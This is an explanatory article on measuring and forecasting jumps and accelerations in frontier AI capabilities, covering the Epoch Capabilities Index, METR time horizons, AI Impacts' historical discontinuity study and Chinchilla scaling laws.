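# The timing of capability jumps in frontier AI under continued scaling

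## What is a capability jump, and how is AI progress measured?

A capability jump in artificial intelligence (AI) is a one-off rise in what the best models can do, above the level that the earlier trend predicted. These models are large language models such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude, general-purpose systems that write text and code, answer questions and operate other software. They have improved as their developers used more computing power on them, and the amount used is still growing. Forecasters disagree about whether the next gains will arrive at a steady pace or whether some will come all at once in the late 2020s. They disagree partly about the technology itself, partly because people use "discontinuity" to mean at least three different things, and partly because measurements of AI capabilities are imprecise.

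### How developers make and run a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, whether or not its developer has released it. The model is a neural network, in effect a huge formula with billions of adjustable numbers, and developers make it by finding good values for those numbers. They start with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a large body of text and code. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to make the correct tokens more probable.

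Loss (log-perplexity) measures how badly a model predicts text it did not see in training, so lower is better. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over all tokens. A model that always gave the correct token a one-in-four chance would have a loss of about 1.39, while a one-in-two chance would bring the loss down to 0.69.

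Reasoning training comes later. The developer gives the model problems to solve, lets it write out its working before it answers, and applies reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that strengthens whatever led to success. This requires a way to tell success from failure, which is easy for a sum or a program that runs or crashes, but much harder for an essay.

Running a trained model also takes computing power, called inference compute. A model allowed to reason for ten minutes uses more of it than one that must answer at once, and often scores better. Users and testers also run the model in a harness, which is software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The same model can therefore get quite different results in two tests if the inference compute or the harness differs.

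Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single additions or multiplications. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would perform about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better algorithms. If a new method gets the same result with half the operations, that gain is a factor of two. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to the results of past training runs, that relate loss or performance to compute, model size or data.

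### How researchers put models on one scale

Most measurements of AI progress start from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark can distinguish between models only within a limited range of ability, because weak models all score near zero and strong ones all score near the maximum. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that scores usually take one to three years to get near the maximum. Scores on different benchmarks also aren't comparable. In Epoch's data, GPT-5 mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-5, scored 78% on a mock mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems.

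The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins these short rulers into a long one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method and applied it to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They assume that each model has a single capability *C*, and that each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, such that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. A computer searches for the capability and difficulty values that best reproduce all the known scores at once. Many models have scores on several of the same benchmarks, so even two models with no benchmark in common end up on the same scale. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (2025) at 150.

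A benchmark's slope strongly affects whether progress looks like a jump. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model that climbs from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, so its progress would look like a jump to someone who watched only ARC-AGI.

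Ho and colleagues acknowledge that giving each model a single number is a simplification. In their data, several Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that involves images. Epoch AI also warns that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, which would inflate the index, and that a model's value may shift slightly as results for other models are added. Still, Ho and colleagues found that capability rose roughly linearly over time, and the method doesn't force that result, because the fit uses no release dates or compute figures.

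METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled human. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR timed people with relevant expertise on three collections of tasks. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that this puts one-second and eight-hour tasks on one axis, on the presumption that an hour-long task is harder than a minute-long one. Each model then attempts each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and METR fits a curve of success rate against the logarithm of human time.

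Suppose a model's curve passes through 75% for tasks that take a person 15 minutes, 50% for one-hour tasks and 25% for four-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is one hour. Its 80% horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also reports for each model, would be about ten minutes. Both horizons are measured by how long the tasks take a person. The model may finish much sooner, and a one-hour horizon does not mean that one could leave it unsupervised for an hour.

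These measurements are rough, with a usual error of about a factor of two in each direction, according to METR (2026), which also finds horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. The error grows when models become too capable for the tasks. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, took this to mean that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of those months was real. In November, METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported that measurement was becoming more difficult. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains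 Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Using longer tasks does not fix a problem with the units. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking humans between about 2 and 30 minutes hardly get more difficult for AI as they get longer. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A small improvement in ability could carry a model across this range and appear as a jump on METR's chart.

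### Jumps, accelerations and threshold abilities

If a capability index rises ten points a year, milestones 40 and 80 points away are four and eight years off. A jump raises the level once, after which progress continues at the old rate, so a ten-point jump brings both milestones one year closer. An acceleration is a lasting increase in the rate. If the rate doubles, the milestones are two and four years off, and a planner who relied on the old trend is wrong about the further one by four years, compared with one year for the jump. A threshold ability concerns a single task that models can hardly do until they reach some level of loss or compute, after which performance rises quickly. The index can stay on trend, with both milestones as far off as before, even when models become able to do a task that none could do a year earlier.

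A single release can reveal a jump if the earlier trend was clear and the gain above it is larger than the measurement error, but it can't establish an acceleration, because the first point on a steeper trend line looks exactly like a jump. The research group AI Impacts waits for two surprises in a row before it treats the faster pace as the new trend. Ho and colleagues offer a statistical test for accelerations, though Epoch AI concedes that the test is designed to detect one clean break and that a real acceleration may begin gradually. An overall index is little help with threshold abilities, so researchers have to test a series of models on the particular task, at closely spaced levels of loss or compute, and include models that still fail it.

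The distinction matters to anyone making a workflow investment, which means spending time or money on prompts, harnesses, test sets, data connections and skills for working with AI models. A jump brings forward the effects of the next model change once, while an acceleration keeps shortening the useful life of whatever one builds. A new threshold ability may make one workaround unnecessary while the rest of the set-up keeps working. The owner's loss depends on the carry-over fraction, the share of the investment's benefit that survives a change of model. For governments, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), recommends that planners name in advance the observations that would make them reconsider, and that monitoring systems look for discontinuities as well as extrapolating trends.

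### The size of a jump in years

Index points mean little by themselves, so it helps to convert a jump into time:

size of jump in years = (observed score − score predicted by the earlier trend) / earlier annual rate.

If the best score is 100 and has been rising by 10 points a year, the trend predicts a score of 110 a year later. If a new model scores 125 instead, it is 15 points above the trend, and the jump is 1.5 years of progress. For a quantity that has grown by doubling, such as the time horizon, we measure the jump in doublings. If horizons have been doubling twice a year and the trend predicts 4 hours, a horizon of 16 hours is two doublings above the trend, or one year of progress.

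The size of a jump depends heavily on the earlier rate of progress. If the index had been rising by only one point a year, the trend would have predicted 101, and the same score of 125 would have been a jump of 24 years. Very large jumps by this measure are therefore more likely in slow fields than in fast ones. The size also depends on the curve fitted to the earlier points, and the choice of curve is partly a matter of judgement.

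### Jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts used this measure to find out how often technology has jumped in the past. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the group gathered about ninety suggestions from sources including social media, a public bounty and searches for abrupt-looking graphs, and pursued those for which it could find data. Because it was looking for jumps, it expected the resulting set to contain far more of them than a random sample would. It counted a departure from the earlier trend as a jump if it equalled more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and as a large jump if it equalled a hundred years or more. It called a jump "robust" if a researcher judged that the earlier trend had been clear enough to make the departure a real surprise.

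AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last updated substantially in 2020, covers 38 trends in about 21 areas. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump of more than ten years, and there were 88 such jumps in all, from 63 events. The stricter standard removes most of them. Ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust, and 12 of the 38 trends (32%) contained one:

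- the Pyramid of Djoser (structure height)
- the steamship *Great Eastern* (ship size)
- the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables (message speed)
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight (travel speed)
- the George Washington Bridge (bridge span)
- the Paris Gun, a German weapon of the First World War (altitude)
- the first nuclear weapons (explosive power by weight)
- the first intercontinental ballistic missile (speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic)
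- the superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇ (superconducting temperature)

Several of these jumps came from steady progress that had to pass a threshold before it affected the metric. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) describes how planes got faster for years without breaking the speed record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles required. The first to make the crossing, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liner. Ballistic missiles are a similar case because they have to travel extremely fast to cover that distance at all, and Grace thinks someone who followed rocket speeds could have forecast the jump.

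Jumps were also more common in qualities that were not an activity's main goal. AI Impacts classed 16 of its metrics as "product features", such as the size of ships, and these averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, against 0.7 for the other 22. The *Great Eastern* was a jump in ship size, but it never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. How far ahead of its time the ship was depends on the assumed curve. It was about 400 years early against an exponential trend, but 11 to 13 years early against the steeper hyperbolic curve that seems to fit warships of the period. An invention's fame was a poor guide to whether it caused a jump. Penicillin caused no jump in American syphilis deaths, and Whitney's cotton gin caused at most a moderate jump, measured against an unclear trend.

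The rate of progress changed sharply at some point in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those, such a change coincided with a jump. This may be the most useful finding for a forecaster, though Grace calls it a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump is a reason to suspect an acceleration, even though the two are different.

As a base rate for AI, the study shows that technologies sometimes jump, but that most of the trends examined had no large, robust jump, even though the sample was chosen to favour jumps. It is much harder to derive a yearly probability for AI from the study. On average, a trend had a 0.1% chance per year of a large, robust jump, but 1.4% of new data points were such jumps. AI produces new records quickly. If it produced ten a year, the second figure would imply a chance of about 13% per year, more than a hundred times the first. The study does not establish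 whether the rate per year or the rate per data point suits AI better.

The ten-year cut-off is a bigger obstacle. Ho and colleagues estimate that frontier models gain about 0.55 of their capability units a year, and they place GPT-5 about 1.05 units above GPT-4. At that pace, a single release would have to advance more than five times the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5 to count as a ten-year jump. AI Impacts found no jump that large in the two AI trends it studied, image recognition and chess. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, was a few years ahead of a very short trend, and the best chess program in 2008 was four years ahead of the chess trend. AI Impacts did not count these advances as jumps, but one of either size would be serious for somebody planning around AI models over the next three years.

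## Have frontier models jumped before?

No broad measure of frontier AI has shown a jump close to AI Impacts' ten-year standard. A smaller jump came in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. The best scores jumped above their earlier trend and then kept rising faster than before. People have since called other releases jumps, especially Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. The evidence for those jumps is weaker, partly because the tests were becoming too easy for the models.

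### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

The best statistical evidence comes from Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which examines four measures of capability. The first is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with data going back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022. The second is the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, which rises in a straight line when the horizon doubles at a steady rate. Epoch built the other two by applying a formula much like the ECI's to individual questions. One is a mathematics index that combines FrontierMath with several sets of easier problems. The other is based on WeirdML V2, a test in which models write programs for unusual machine-learning problems.

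Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure:

- a single straight line, which means a constant rate of progress
- two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others
- a line that may bend once, at whatever date fits best
- a line that steepens slowly, with the logarithm of time
- a quadratic curve
- a power-law curve
- an exponential curve
- a hyperbolic curve, which goes to infinity on a finite date

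A flexible curve can follow past scores closely and still predict badly, so Epoch judged the curves on data it had held back. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to models released by June 2024 and measured how far the predictions missed the later scores. It then added models to the fitted data one at a time, repeating the procedure after each. It had decided beforehand to rank the curves mainly by their error over the following six months. Frequent releases can also look like fast progress, so Epoch ran the analysis on four versions of the data. One version contained only record-setting models, and another only the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The broad conclusions were the same in all four.

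The two separate lines predicted best on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. The line for reasoning models starts higher than the other, which is the jump, and is about two to three times as steep, which is the acceleration. On WeirdML V2, the single straight line predicted best, with no sign of a jump or an acceleration.

Several curves that bend upwards fit nearly as well as the two lines, so Epoch can't determine the present growth rate precisely. It counted a curve as a serious rival if it beat the winning model in at least 5% of trials that left out a data point or a block of them. Epoch calls this an approximate technique, not a formal test. The choice of curve hardly affects forecasts for the next six months, but it greatly affects forecasts for the end of the decade. Suppose the best score will rise 15 points over the next year. After six months, a straight-line forecast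 and one in which each year's gain is 30% larger than the last differ by only half a point. After three years, the straight line has risen 45 points and the curve about 60, a difference equal to a year of progress at the present rate.

The study also can't show which change in training caused the break, because within a few months developers used more reinforcement learning, spent more inference compute, and had models write out their reasoning. The forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* argues that the resulting pace is temporary. Time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year in the data to January 2026. The post expects slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending. A developer can multiply a small budget quickly, but not one that already makes up much of the total. If this is right, the years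 since 2024 will look like one long jump between two slower trends. The slowdown had not appeared in the ECI by September 2026, when Epoch still estimated the trend at 14 points a year.

### Why WeirdML V2 may differ

The three measures that accelerated mostly test mathematics and programming. The laboratories have deliberately worked on these fields, where reinforcement learning is easiest to apply because a computer can check the results. Epoch therefore warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check.

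This doesn't quite explain WeirdML V2, since a computer scores that test too. Epoch suggests that the test's conditions are unusual. A model gets five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on that kind of work. So automatic checking may make rapid gains possible, while the developers' choice of training tasks determines where the gains appear. Epoch could also easily have missed a break in the trend, because it had only about a year of WeirdML V2 data from before reasoning models.

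I would be wrong to read the one flat result as proof that the acceleration is confined to mathematics and code.

 Nobody in this debate has yet produced a comparably long series of scores for work that only people can judge.

### The size of the 2024 jump

For 2024, the result of the jump formula depends most on the choice of earlier rate of progress. Claude 3.5 Sonnet set an ECI record of 130.0 on 20 June 2024, and o1-preview raised it to 136.6 on 12 September, 84 days later.

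| Period | Earlier rate (points a year) | Predicted rise | Actual rise | Size of jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June to September 2024 | 8 | 1.8 | 6.6 | 0.6 years |
| June to September 2024 | 3.3 | 0.8 | 6.6 | 1.8 years |
| June to September 2026 | 14 | 3.3 | 4.5 | about 1 month |

The rate of 8 points a year follows from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which put growth at about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. The rate of 3.3 is the slope between only two records, GPT-4's 125.8 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130.0. GPT-4 was far ahead of its time, so a baseline that starts from it will look slow, and 1.8 years is probably too high. The true figure could also be below 0.6 years. If the faster trend began in April, as in Epoch's fit, o1-preview was only about two and a half months ahead of that trend, and most of its gain was part of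 the acceleration.

OpenAI began to roll out GPT-6 Astra, listed in the last row of the table, on 3 September 2026. It raised the record from 162.5 to 167, 1.2 points more than the trend predicted. Two editions of Epoch's tables differ by 0.4 points on o1. If the old record were that much higher and Astra's score that much lower, two-thirds of Astra's lead over the trend would disappear. Scores on OpenAI's internal version of the index have risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Measured against that pace, Astra's lead shrinks to two weeks.

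OpenAI released its next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that it tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 62 on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, though Fable still led at its most expensive setting. This is a different index, and a tie with a rival can't show where the trend lies, but one would not expect that result from a model far ahead of the trend.

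### Benchmarks that leapt while the index did not

Progress on two benchmarks in 2026 looked more like a jump. One of them, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported a score of 0.5% for the best frontier model at about the time of the benchmark's release in March. On its standard harness, the foundation then measured 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September. Astra reached 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own memory features.

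When Epoch launched FrontierMath Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest set of problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI model had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores are not quite comparable, because Epoch had corrected the problem set and reduced it from 50 problems to 43 between them.

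Part of the explanation is the S-shaped curve that relates capability to benchmark scores. With Epoch's estimated slope of 0.21 for the original ARC-AGI, a model has to gain about 21 ECI points to go from 10% to 90%. At 14 points a year, that takes a year and a half, compared with nearly four years for WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08. Scores on a benchmark can therefore stay near zero for years and then saturate between two annual reviews, even though the underlying pace hasn't changed. With dozens of benchmarks in use, some are always on the steep part of the curve, and those make the news.

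This accounts for much of the rise on FrontierMath Tier 4. The best ECI score rose 17 points between GPT-5 (August 2025) and Astra. With a slope of 0.21, that should have raised the Tier 4 score from 5% to about 65%. The rest of the rise could come from a steeper slope, the corrected problems, or an unusual gain in mathematics.

The same calculation predicts far too low a score for ARC-AGI-3. Over the five months between the first and last scores, the trend implies a gain of about six ECI points, enough to lift a model from 0.5% to about 2%, but the actual score was 62.7%. Unless ARC-AGI-3 has a far steeper slope than its predecessor, models improved at this kind of puzzle much faster than they improved in general. Solving these puzzles looks like a threshold ability. Such a leap barely moves the ECI because one unusual score carries little weight among many others.

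A jump on another narrow measure is more impressive because researchers had written down a forecast. The measure is the length of task, in human time, that a model can complete with 50% success when it must answer without writing out any reasoning. From data up to April 2026, the researchers predicted that this horizon would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes. Even the bottom of the wider range, 8 minutes, is more than a year ahead of the first forecast, and the middle is about three years ahead. The estimate is imprecise because Astra could do nearly all the test tasks, but Astra clearly beat the forecast.

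Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects to all such comparisons because no measure of AI capability has equal intervals. One more degree on a thermometer always means the same amount of extra heat, but a small step in a capability score could be a large gain in usefulness, or the reverse. The objection applies to the ECI as much as to ARC-AGI-3, so "0.6 years" is a statement about one index. It has less force against the finding that something changed in 2024, since three measures built in different ways all show a break. But the three overlap in subject matter, so a distortion common to mathematics and programming tests would affect all of them.

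### Was Claude Mythos Preview a jump?

In May 2026 METR added Mythos Preview to its time-horizon chart, with a time horizon of "at least 16 hours". METR had cautioned that measurements at that level were noisy, but many people on social media took this as a sign that AI was taking off, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*.

How far Mythos was above the trend depends on which trend one uses. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 3 hours in August 2025, and METR tested Mythos seven months later. If horizons double every seven months, METR's original estimate, the trend predicts 6 hours, and Mythos's 16 hours put it about ten months ahead. If they double every four months, the more recent estimate, the trend predicts about 10 hours, and Mythos was less than three months ahead. The gap between 10 and 16 hours is within METR's usual error of a factor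 of two. But 16 hours was a lower bound, so the true lead could have been larger.

METR's tasks could not settle the matter. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with this set of tasks, because a model that solves nearly all of them leaves too few failures to show the upper limit of its ability. The problem had already appeared with Claude Opus 4.6, which had an estimate of about 14.5 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed that estimate to 8 or 20 hours.

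Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, points out that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that the tasks cover only software. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that Mythos managed tasks of about 4 hours at 80% success, so the task set could still measure it at that stricter standard. Marcus also suspects that much of the recent gain came from tools such as code interpreters rather than the models themselves. His best argument is that Mythos was close to the trend on the ECI, which covers more than software.

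Later ECI records support him. If Mythos had brought a half-year jump in general capability, later records should have been about 7 points above the old trend. The record of 9 June 2026 was 162.5. Extending the trend from GPT-5's 150 at 14 points a year gives 161.7, so the frontier was less than one point, or about three weeks, ahead.

There could still have been a jump confined to software, which a broad index would dilute. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that public models alone could support a one-time jump at Mythos with no other change of pace. He thinks unreleased models rule this out. When they are included, METR estimates that Anthropic's own index has risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports this estimate. On his reading, Mythos was an early point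 on a steeper trend line. The public evidence fits a general jump less well than it fits a model that was strong at software work and somewhere between on trend and several months ahead of it.

### How far to trust the time-horizon data

If METR's human times are wrong, a jump on its chart may be wrong too. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the data are so poor that the chart shows almost nothing of substance. He examined the original version, in which 97 of the 170 tasks came from the HCAST collection. The HCAST tasks supplied nearly all the points between one minute and five hours.

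METR recruited the people it timed mainly through its employees' professional networks, and Witkin estimates that it ended up with about three successful attempts per HCAST task. It paid participants by the hour, which rewards slowness, although it also paid bonuses for quick success. Witkin also objects that models may have seen the answers. About a third of all HCAST tasks have public solutions, and he estimates that almost two-thirds of the HCAST tasks on the chart carry some risk of such exposure. A newer model trained on more of the web could then appear to jump in capability because it had memorised more.

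METR itself has listed several ways in which its tasks are easier than real work. They can all be scored automatically, which leaves little room for judgement. The model doesn't have to deal with other agents, seldom has to use resources sparingly, rarely faces serious consequences for a single mistake, and works in an environment that changes only when the model acts. METR also rated the tasks for "messiness", and no model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks METR should have made that its main result.

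These faults affect the estimated horizons more than the doubling time. If every human time were double its true value, every horizon would be too, and the doubling time would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation. By contrast, an error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, and counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28–47%. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, the doubling time could be wrong as well, but this possible bias remains untested.

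A sound long-run trend is of limited help in identifying jumps, however, because a jump involves only one or two points, and single points are the least reliable part of the data. Fithian and his co-author Drew Nguyen don't dispute the exponential growth, but they found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. GPT-4's horizon was 4 minutes and o1's was 40, so most of the rise associated with the first reasoning models falls within that range. The ECI and the mathematics index are therefore better evidence for the 2024 jump than METR's chart.

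### METR's update of November 2026

In its 20 November update, METR tried to extend the range of task lengths it can measure. The hardest of the earlier tasks took people about 30 hours, and Lee estimates that timing one person on a single 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. In March, a METR researcher had warned in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her colleagues might not be able to build software tasks long enough for the models of late 2026. Agents had already completed some very well-specified projects, such as a C compiler, that would take people weeks or months.

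Kinniment and colleagues responded with longer tasks, a new index (the MCI) to accompany the time horizon, and robustness checks and diagnostics. According to Newsroom America, METR estimated how long people would need for the added tasks. Adding them allows longer time horizons to be measured but weakens the link to timed human work. Fithian and Nguyen note that METR already relied on an expert's value for 29% of the earlier tasks because it had no valid human timings for them.

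The update found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, and that models were weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. In one test, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that models are less capable at such work, but METR would need to give the same tasks to a succession of models to show that they are also improving more slowly at it.

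OpenAI has begun to publish such a series from its own research. *Research acceleration* reports that the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed by themselves rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. Success varied widely with the work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that runs finished models. The 25% figure shows that programming tasks are not all easy for AI just because a computer can run the result. Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, compared with 4 hours for Mythos on METR's tasks. According to iXBT, OpenAI warns that researchers may also have changed what they delegate as the agents improved. Harder assignments would hide a gain in the models, and easier ones would exaggerate it.

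## What do scaling laws predict, and where do they stop?

Scaling laws predict a model's loss from its size, training data and compute, accurately enough that a developer can estimate the result of a large training run from much smaller ones. Forecasting what a future model will be able to do also requires predicting test scores from loss or compute, which is much less reliable. Scaling laws also don't cover changes in how developers train or run models, such as the arrival of reasoning models in 2024.

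### The loss formula

Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power law in model size, data and compute. Under a power law, every tenfold increase in the input multiplies the output by the same factor. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, then asked how to divide a fixed compute budget between a larger model and more data. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to about 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They concluded that size and data should grow together, so that a model twice as large gets twice as many tokens. They trained a model called Chinchilla on this principle, and their formula is widely known as the Chinchilla law:

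L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- *L* is the loss.
- *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens.
- *E* is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with an infinitely large model and endless data, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty.
- *A*/*N*^*a* is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size, and *B*/*D*^*b* the extra loss from limited data. Their sum is the reducible loss.
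- *A*, *B*, *E* and the exponents *a* and *b* are constants, which researchers estimate from finished training runs.

Training takes about 6*ND* FLOP, so on a fixed budget a larger model must be trained on less data. Compute-optimal training uses the combination of *N* and *D* that gives the lowest loss for that budget. If a developer always picks that combination as compute *C* grows, both extra terms shrink at the same rate, and the reducible loss is proportional to C^(−ab/(a+b)).

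The 2022 fit has *a* = 0.3392 and *b* = 0.2849, which gives an exponent of 0.155. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the reducible loss by 30%, since 10^(−0.155) is about 0.70. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) corrected the fit to *a* = 0.3478 and *b* = 0.3658, which raises the exponent to 0.178 and the cut to 34%.

| | 2022 fit | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss | 1.693 | 1.817 |
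| Reducible loss at 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.207 | 0.143 |
| Reducible loss at 10²⁵ FLOP | 0.145 | 0.095 |
| Total loss at 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.900 | 1.960 |
| Total loss at 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.838 | 1.912 |

The total loss falls by only 2–3%, because most of it is irreducible. In the 2022 fit, the model's typical probability for the correct next token rises from 15.0% to 15.9%. Nobody could tell from this whether the new model can repair a program that the old one could not.

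### How well researchers know the constants

Besiroglu and colleagues did not have the original data, so they read the losses of 240 training runs off the colours of the dots in one of Hoffmann's charts. They found that the published constants fitted those runs badly. One reason was that rounding *b* from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical data set. The other was a setting that stopped the computer's search for the best constants too early. That setting also produced error margins so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. The faulty constants imply about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones imply about 20, the ratio Hoffmann's team used for Chinchilla.

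The search involves some judgement. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which a computer takes each initial guess on a grid, improves it step by step, and keeps the best result. The original grid has 4,500 points, and its limits and spacing follow rules of thumb.

Errors also grow with distance from the data. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with a revised one on the Farseer collection of training runs. For models larger than those in the fit, the Chinchilla formula's error was about twice its error inside the fitted range, and for the most distant runs it was about three times as large. The revised formula more than halved the error at moderate distances but barely reduced it for the most distant runs. Forecasts usually concern distant runs. The largest models in Hoffmann's fit can't have used much more than 5 × 10²² FLOP, so even the worked example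 above extrapolates by a factor of 20 to 200.

### From loss to test scores

Plotted against the logarithm of compute, test scores often follow an S-shaped curve. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, derive the shape from the loss formula. Suppose that a model gives each correct token a probability of e^(−L), where *L* is now only the reducible loss, and that an answer consists of *T* tokens which must all be right. Then

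accuracy = e^(−LT).

A model with a reducible loss of 0.03 per token gets a 100-token answer right 5% of the time. If each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by 30%, accuracy rises to 12%, 23%, 36% and then 49%. The gains eventually shrink, since accuracy can't exceed 100%. Longer answers need more compute to reach the same accuracy, so a model may do well on problems with short answers while still failing nearly all those with long ones. The derivation assumes that errors on different tokens are independent, which is unrealistic when one wrong step leads to the next. It explains the general shape of the curve better than it predicts any particular score.

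Fitting such a curve requires many models, and most developers release only a few sizes of each. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) instead pooled 77 public models from 21 families, where a family is a set of models of different sizes built with the same recipe. Three numbers per model captured about 97% of the variation in scores on common benchmarks. Within a family, the most important of the three rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. The families differed mainly in how much capability they gained from the same compute. An S-curve then linked the three numbers to scores on harder tests.

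Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to 47 models that had used at most 8.4 × 10²² FLOP and tested them on 30 larger ones. The curves worked even for tasks that other researchers had considered unpredictable, such as unscrambling words and multiplying two-digit numbers. Predictions from training compute alone were much worse. The team published its curves in May 2024 and checked them four months later against 20 newly released models, where they also worked well. Using data only from weaker models, they could predict GPT-4's scores on tests of agents, which act over many steps.

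This is good evidence that different abilities improve together. But predicting a model's scores on the hard tests this way requires its scores on the easy tests. If nobody has trained the model yet, a forecaster must first guess those easy scores from compute, and also guess how efficiently the new model family will use that compute.

### How often the link fails

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported a regular relation between loss and task performance. Only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. On the rest, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, showed no trend, fluctuated too much, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

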